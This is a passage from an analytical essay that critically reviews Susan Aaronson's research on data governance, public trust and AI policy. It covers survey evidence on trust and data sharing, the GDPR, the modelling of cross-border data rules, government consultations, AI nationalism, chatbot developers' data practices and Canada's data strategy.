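Aaronson cites three surveys. In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that many people feared that firms used their data without consent and might use it to discriminate against or manipulate them. In the same year, CIGI and the polling company Ipsos reported that 75 percent of users who distrusted the internet partly blamed social media. (Aaronson's January draft says 75 percent of all 25,000 users polled, which would be a much more striking result.) In 2021, the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that British people thought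 of data mainly as personal data, and so in terms of privacy and security. The centre concluded that the country could gain the benefits of data only by building public trust in its use.

Aaronson introduces the first two as evidence of declining trust, but her figures are for single years and cannot show a decline. They are also all about attitudes, and to support the first step of her argument she would need evidence that distrustful people share less data.

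Bauer and his co-authors looked for that evidence in Germany in April 2018. They asked online survey panel members how far they trusted university researchers, among others, not to pass their personal data to third parties. Some answered on a scale from 0 to 10, while others gave a probability. Bauer's team then asked for permission to link each person's answers to social insurance records, which cover details such as past unemployment. About 71 percent of the 1,054 people in the analysis agreed.

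Going from no trust to complete trust raised the estimated probability of consent by only about 3 percentage points, and Bauer and colleagues concluded that trust and consent were unrelated. General concern about privacy did predict refusal, but Bauer and colleagues asked about it at the end of the survey, when respondents may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just decided.

This result counts against the idea that people share only with those they trust, but it does not show that trust never matters. People who join a survey panel have already agreed to share something, so the most distrustful were probably missing. University researchers are also unusual recipients, and people might be more careful with a company. In the laboratory experiments that Bauer and his co-authors review, people were generally more willing to hand over money when they expected their partner to return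 it. Trust may matter more for starting a relationship than for continuing one.

More recent surveys about AI show a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 percent used AI regularly, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. A lack of trust evidently did not stop at least 20 percent of respondents from regularly using a product they found useful. Some 58 percent considered the technology untrustworthy, more than in a survey from before the release of ChatGPT, according to Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025).

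The differences between countries are also awkward for Aaronson's argument. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones, while the Hub finds that high-income countries do best on its metric of data governance. Australia was among the Hub's top five for the fourth year in a row in 2024, according to George Washington University, and the Hub's researchers wrote that citizens of the leading countries could generally trust that their data was protected. Yet just 30 percent of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share in any country, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The two findings do not contradict each other, because people can distrust AI and still trust their government with data. Australia may also have careful rules because its citizens are wary, but good data governance had not made them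 confident about AI.

### Can governments raise trust?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offered a good test of whether privacy law raises trust, because it took effect across the union in May 2018. In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Germany around that date and ran an experiment that gave some respondents information about the law. Neither approach showed that the GDPR had increased trust. One possible reason is that many people knew little about it. Across three rounds of the survey, respondents said 3,793 times that they knew of the regulation, but in about a third of those cases they gave no answer that showed real understanding of it.

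ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (2018) that some basic protection raises trust but stricter rules add little. It compares privacy rules to the safety standard for bicycle helmets, which must survive a two-metre fall onto an anvil. Raising the standard to three metres would make helmets more expensive without making people trust cycling more, because the existing standard already covers most common accidents. Stricter privacy rules likewise raise companies' costs and reduce their advertising revenue, leaving them less to spend on services. ITIF therefore expects the use of digital services to rise with regulation at first and then fall.

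ITIF compared survey answers across countries, along with the growth of internet access, social media and online shopping before and after a European privacy law took effect. Use grew faster in the United States than in the EU. Countries with limited regulation even showed higher trust than heavily regulated ones, according to ITIF's press release *Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (2018). These comparisons are weak evidence of cause and effect, because the EU and the United States differ in many ways besides privacy law, and distrust may lead voters to demand strict rules. ITIF concedes that it lacked the data to settle how regulation and trust are related. Its position is also compatible with Aaronson's argument in countries that already have little protection, which by her account would include the United States.

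The most favourable numbers for trust come from the OECD and World Trade Organization's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), which simulates changes in the rules on moving data across borders. If all countries removed these rules, trade costs would fall, but so would customers' willingness to pay, and global GDP would drop by 0.91 percent. If all countries instead adopted fairly open rules with safeguards, global GDP would rise by 1.77 percent and exports by 3.6 percent.

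However, nobody measured the trust in this model. The economists first estimated how data rules change trade costs, using trade statistics. They then took a small business questionnaire in which firms had estimated the effect of such rules on their costs and their sales, and calculated:

Change in sales = change in trade costs × (firms' expected change in sales ÷ firms' expected change in costs)

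Suppose firms expected safeguards to raise their costs by 4 percent and their sales by 6 percent. The ratio of the sales increase to the cost increase would be 1.5, so the economists would convert a 2 percent change in trade costs into a 3 percent change in sales and enter that in the model as a change in trust. They averaged the ratio over all firms and sectors because the sample was small. The finding that the loss of trust outweighs the savings therefore depends largely on some businesses' guesses about their customers.

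Even if accurate, these figures do not support the claim that trust gives a country an advantage over others. The largest gains come when every country adopts safeguards, and low and lower-middle-income countries benefit most, with GDP gains of over 4 percent. In this model, trust makes trade more valuable for everyone, much as a common technical standard would.

Governments have had some success with arrangements that depend less on attitudes. In *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, Tan (2025) writes that trust remains difficult to put into practice, both politically and in the details of policy, but she describes several working schemes. Under the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, for example, companies can volunteer to be certified against 50 enforceable privacy requirements. Certification gives foreign customers some assurance about a company even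 if they don't know or like it. Aaronson's argument is more convincing if it is about this kind of trustworthiness, because certification and adequacy can give a country's firms access to data that they would otherwise lose, although the advantage shrinks as more countries qualify.

### Responding to the public

Aaronson includes public participation among the policies that build trust, and the Hub has tracked whether governments take it seriously. In 2022 it found that most countries sought comments on their data strategies and laws, but many did little to change their policies in response. Most had also set up advisory committees, generally of academic and business experts. In 2024 it found that only four of 68 countries and the European Union had listened and responded to the comments.

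This is a poor record for governments that say they want to be trusted. Even if all four were among the seven that Aaronson credits with seeking trust, the other three did not respond. People who comment and hear nothing back may well end up more cynical than if nobody had asked them. George Washington University reported in 2022 that Aaronson warned that failing to govern data democratically and accountably "will undermine trust in the polity and economy as a whole". That is plausible, but the Hub's data cannot show whether she is right, because it covers what governments do, not how much their citizens trust them.

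## From data strategies to AI policy

*A Future Built on Data*, published five months before ChatGPT's release, treats AI as one of several services, along with cloud computing, that governments hope to build on data. Aaronson says that Saudi Arabia and Singapore concentrated on AI, while the European Union was more interested in connected devices. AI has since become the main subject of her research, and governments have reorganised much of their data policy around it.

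### The forecast about large pools of data

Aaronson expects AI to need large pools of data less over time. She explains why in a footnote to the January draft of *A Future Built on Data*, but not in the published paper. Her reason is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the score it receives. Such a system can generate its own data through simulations, so the volume of data might matter less.

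Developers' own documents support only part of this. Self-generated data did become important, but developers added it to huge collections of existing material. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), Aaronson and Michael Moreno, a research associate at the Hub's university, examined technical reports from four companies. Google listed web documents, code, images, audio and video among its training data. OpenAI used the public internet, data from partners and data from users, and xAI also used data it had generated internally. All three, like the Chinese company DeepSeek, also used reinforcement learning.

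Developers also pay for data. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, writes that they generally want larger and more representative data sets and often supplement their own data with scraped data or data licensed from brokers. Sen (2026), in *The Missing Pillar of Canada's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, notes that such licensing is becoming more common and that Reddit earns significant revenue from it. This spending suggests that firms' need for data has not fallen. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the statistical properties of real ones, can reduce privacy risks, but someone must have the real records first.

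Data may also be getting scarcer for those who cannot pay. Data Stewards' *Looking Back to the Future* summarises a panel discussion with Aaronson about a possible "data winter", a rapid decline in access to data for public-interest purposes.

### More AI strategies than data strategies

In the Hub's 2021 data, 37 governments (71 percent of the sample) had an AI strategy and ten (about 19 percent) had a national data strategy, so at least 27 had the first without the second. Aaronson and colleagues thought the number of AI strategies reflected AI's importance to the economy and public concern about its use in decisions. Both reasons also apply to data. An AI strategy may be easier to write, because a government can promise money for research and training without deciding who may use whose records.

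By October 2022 the Hub counted 43 AI strategies among 68 countries and the European Union, or 62 percent. The share fell even though the number rose, because AI strategies were less common among the 17 cases the Hub had added to its sample.

The term "AI strategy" also has no precise definition. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) rely on the same OECD web page that Aaronson had cited for data strategies, and concede that the OECD does not explicitly define the term.

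### Who comments on AI policy

Aaronson and Zable wanted to know whether, how and when governments had informed and consulted their citizens about AI strategies. They started from the Hub's list of 43 and looked for evidence that governments had consulted citizens before publishing each strategy. Only 18 governments had tried to engage citizens, and 13 of those had openly invited comments. Just four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) showed how comments had changed the text.

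Germany is the only one of the four with a national data strategy in the 2022 comparison. The other six governments that Aaronson had credited with seeking trust through their data strategies are not on the list. Even the listed governments may not have consulted the public well. Aaronson and Zable cite research by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, which found the consultations in Chile and Uruguay inadequate, along with those in Brazil and Colombia. Officials in these countries asked for comments late and did too little to include remote communities and people without internet access.

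In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked more closely at three consultations: an American agency's on AI models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), Australia's on responsible AI, and Colombia's on a roadmap for adopting AI ethically. They sorted the respondents into groups, asked what each government had done to inform and recruit them, and checked whether it had used their comments.

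Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Aaronson and Moreno object that less than 1 percent of each population took part. That standard is unrealistic, since 1 percent of Australians would mean over 250,000 submissions. Comparing the countries is more useful. Australia received about 19 submissions per million people, Colombia between one and two, and the United States about one. Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and several smaller meetings.

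Aaronson and Moreno's complaint that consultations attract mostly insiders best fits Colombia, where 42 of the 73 respondents came from academia. In the United States, 241 of the 326 respondents were individuals, and 81 of those were anonymous, so the number of insiders is unknown. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries did little with what they heard, and that this is unlikely to build trust. That is reasonable, but the researchers did not ask citizens in either study whether being consulted, or ignored, had changed their trust in the government.

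### The data behind chatbots

In two 2024 papers, Aaronson turned from how AI policy is made to what it contains. One of them, *Data Disquiet*, covers how governments responded to worries about the data used to build chatbots. For this qualitative study, she chose governments that had taken specific steps on web scraping (automated copying of websites) or generative AI, and examined four issues: copyright, personal data, the treatment of open-access websites, and the accuracy and completeness of data sets.

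Aaronson found that governments were responding piecemeal. They regulated data by type, with separate rules for personal data and intellectual property, although a chatbot's developer mixes all types together. They had not settled whether scraping was legal across borders, and they had not done enough to make developers disclose where their data came from. When The Washington Post analysed one of Google's data sets, the top three sources were a patent site, Wikipedia and Scribd, a subscription library, but outsiders rarely get even that much detail. Aaronson wants governments to give developers incentives to disclose more about how they assemble their data sets.

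Openness would help people whose work or personal details end up in a data set. It would do less about false answers, which Aaronson attributes to flawed data sets or mistaken assumptions in the models. A language model predicts likely words, so it can invent a plausible answer about something that its training data covers accurately but rarely. Aaronson's opening example suggests another remedy, which is to hold companies liable for what their chatbots tell customers. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong advice about fares, a Canadian tribunal was able to order the airline to pay him a partial refund without knowing anything about the training data.

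### AI nationalism

In 2022 Aaronson described governments' pursuit of competitive advantage without much criticism. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, her 2024 CIGI paper, is far more critical. She distinguishes policies that advance domestic AI from those that, intentionally or not, hamper the production or trade of foreign AI. She calls the second kind AI nationalism. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet on AI Nationalism* summarises her argument that a government can hold back its competitors by limiting access to data, capital, expertise or computing power.

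The 2025 journal article develops this paper around four questions: what governments do to nurture AI, whether their actions distort trade, whether some governments gain at other countries' expense, and what follows. Aaronson answers the first by process tracing, which follows causes and effects within a single case, and the others using selected examples and the economic literature. Her extreme example is the United States, which limited China's access to chips, personal data and capital. In 2022 she had criticised Saudi Arabia for not explaining how it would reach its goals, but its method became fairly clear in 2024, when it announced plans to invest $40 billion in AI developers at home and abroad.

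Aaronson finds that AI nationalism seems to help the countries that already have the largest technology firms, and that it is a poor way to build trust between nations. She also says most countries have not adopted such policies. Her examples are therefore better evidence about a few rich governments than about a worldwide trend.

The phrase "with or without direct intent" creates a problem for her wider argument. Aaronson lists the EU's adequacy decisions among the rules that may distort trade, since only fifteen countries had qualified by 2024. Yet she has long criticised the United States for lacking a comprehensive privacy law, and she counts personal data protection among the policies that build trust. A government that followed her advice on privacy could be accused of distorting trade. She acknowledges that trade agreements make exceptions for privacy but does not say how to tell a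 justified restriction from a nationalist one.

### Is data governance ready for AI?

Aaronson brings these concerns together in her essay *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (November 2024). She argues that the data used for AI is global and opaque, and that governments make rules for data and AI separately. Without shared international rules, she argues, developers will struggle to build accurate, complete and representative data sets, so AI will remain flawed and users may lose trust in it.

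The best-supported claim is that the data is global and opaque. Developers combine material scraped from around the world with proprietary data, which they control and rarely describe. The technical reports that Aaronson and Moreno examined a year later still listed broad kinds of data, such as "web documents", so nobody could judge from them whether a data set was representative.

Her evidence that governments keep the two sets of rules apart is more mixed. She points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned data 76 times but included little about how to govern it. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The legal scholar Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, agrees that American and European initiatives have dealt mainly with the risks of models and their uses, and less with the data sets behind them. But some governments in Aaronson's own examples connected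 the two. China required providers of generative AI to use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal data and work to improve the quality of training data. Japan and Singapore loosened their rules to let developers scrape copyrighted work. The EU's AI Act contains relatively little about data, she says, but it obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

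The weakest step in the argument is the claim that missing international rules lead to poor data sets. Aaronson shows convincingly that the rules are missing. About 90 members of the World Trade Organization were negotiating on digital trade, but their draft of July 2024 had no binding language on the free flow of data and nothing on AI. The United States had withdrawn its support for certain provisions on data flows in November 2023. But developers scraped much of the web without waiting for an agreement.

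Shared rules might leave AI developers with less data if they required consent from everyone whose work or personal details were used. A trade agreement would also do little for people whose languages hardly appear online. Aaronson is more convincing when she warns that governments are closing off large pools of data in the name of national security. Those restrictions do shrink the supply, and international rules might limit them. But she never says how complete a data set would have to be, so it's hard to tell how much any rule would help.

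Aaronson ends her argument by warning that users and policymakers may lose trust in AI over time, and that users and investors might then turn to other ways of analysing data. So far people have not abandoned AI. The 47-country survey of 2025 found that people distrusted it but used it heavily. Parker and Potts (2026), in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, cite an OECD survey in which 41 percent of people across 33 countries did not trust their government to use AI transparently. Aaronson may still be right about particular uses, such as medical advice, or about voters, who can demand restrictions on a product they use every day.

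Aaronson put the case better in June 2024, when she told George Washington University that governments should work towards accurate and representative data sets so that AI systems would be "worthy of our trust". Making the systems trustworthy is a reason to improve the data even if people would use them anyway.

### What chatbot developers owe their users

Aaronson and Moreno repeat the stronger claim in their 2026 study of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, writing that users who don't feel safe will neither trust the technology nor use it. They say in the same paper that people around the world use chatbots widely, despite lawsuits and well-known failures.

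To find out whether the four companies act responsibly towards users, they searched the companies' websites for policies on matters such as self-harm and personal data, read the technical reports, and put five questions to an older and a newer chatbot from each company. The three sources gave inconsistent information. None of the companies named a person responsible for the conduct of its models. Newer chatbots mostly described more specific procedures for protecting users than older ones did. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) had announced an earlier version of the study, about the same four chatbots.

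Aaronson and Moreno concede that a chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's practices. GPT-4o's answer to them was that OpenAI trained on conversations only if users opted in, while GPT-5's was that it might do so unless they opted out, so users cannot rely on the product to explain the policy. According to the study, all four companies require users to opt out if they don't want their data used for training. This matters for the data feedback loop because a company that trains on conversations by default can get proprietary data from its users without first winning their trust.

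Aaronson has also returned to competition between countries. According to George Washington University's *Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing* (2026), she and Moreno argue in another publication that AI-enabled manufacturing could cause overcapacity and change which countries and firms dominate markets.

### Data plans since 2022

Several governments in the 2022 comparison have replaced or extended their plans, and in the EU and Britain AI has become a main reason for sharing data. The European Commission published a Data Union Strategy in November 2025, subtitled "Unlocking Data for AI". Its 2020 strategy was about a single market for data, with AI as one of many uses. The British government is planning a National Data Library. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, it also agreed to look for at least five valuable public data sets that it could open to AI researchers and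 companies.

The shift is less complete elsewhere. Germany's 2023 strategy, *Progress through Data Use*, aimed to get more and better data into use generally. China set up a National Data Administration the same year to coordinate the sharing and development of data, and its "Data Elements X" plan for 2024–2026 covers twelve fields, from manufacturing to health care. This continues the older Chinese idea of data as a factor of production, with AI as one use among many. Singapore's Smart Nation 2.0 plan of October 2024 makes trust one of three goals, alongside growth and community, which gives it a more prominent place than in the passages Aaronson quoted from the 2018 plan.

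The United States still approaches data through AI and the government's own records. Under the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, it is building a platform that uses federal scientific data sets to train AI models for research. Like the earlier *Federal Data Strategy*, the mission covers public data, and it would not count as a national data strategy on Aaronson's test. The Hub's praise for American policy also soon became outdated. In 2024 its researchers found that only 42 percent of their sample had responsible AI initiatives. They said that the United States "shines" in this respect, partly because of an executive order that President Trump revoked seven months later.

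### Canada's missing data plan

Canada's AI strategy shows the gaps that can arise without a supporting data strategy. Sen argues that the federal government has paid for research, talent and computing but has neglected the supply of data. The 2025/26 budget set aside $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure but proposed no new plan for data sharing. When the government set up a task force on AI strategy in 2025, its priorities included safe systems that strengthen public trust, but the minister did not explicitly mention data supply.

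Sen's main proposal is a pilot programme that would give private firms access to some of Statistics Canada's confidential data. One candidate is a database with millions of records of emergency and outpatient visits. A firm could use it to train a model that estimates how a patient's risk of dying rises with waiting time, and hospitals could use the results to decide where more staff would save the most lives. Sen also wants more synthetic data, supervised environments for testing AI, and a legal test for weighing the social benefits of sharing against the harm to privacy.

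These records could be very useful for narrow predictions, though they would be of little use for building a general chatbot. The danger is that researchers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. After Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings without names in 2006, researchers identified some customers by matching their ratings with public reviews. Sen therefore suggests methods such as adding statistical noise to the data, or sending the model to the data so that the records never leave their owner. Canadians gave Statistics Canada their information because they trust it, and Sen accepts that the pilot must preserve this trust. That may be difficult if firms use the data for purposes such as customer segmentation, one of the uses Sen lists.

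The government's own consultation in October 2025 produced similar requests, including calls to close gaps in computing, data and connectivity and to protect Canadian data, according to a summary by ISED, Canada's industry department. Canada had a new AI strategy by June 2026, and critics quickly attacked its approach to trust. Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* argues that trustworthy regulation has to begin with public engagement, much as Aaronson and Zable argued three years earlier.

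Baysal (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Strategy*, makes a different objection, which applies to both Aaronson's work and Canadian policy. Baysal argues that governments must govern the decisions that AI systems shape as well as the data those systems use. A bank could train a model on accurate, representative and lawfully obtained records and still use it to refuse loans unfairly. Better data governance would not give the rejected customer an explanation or a right of appeal.
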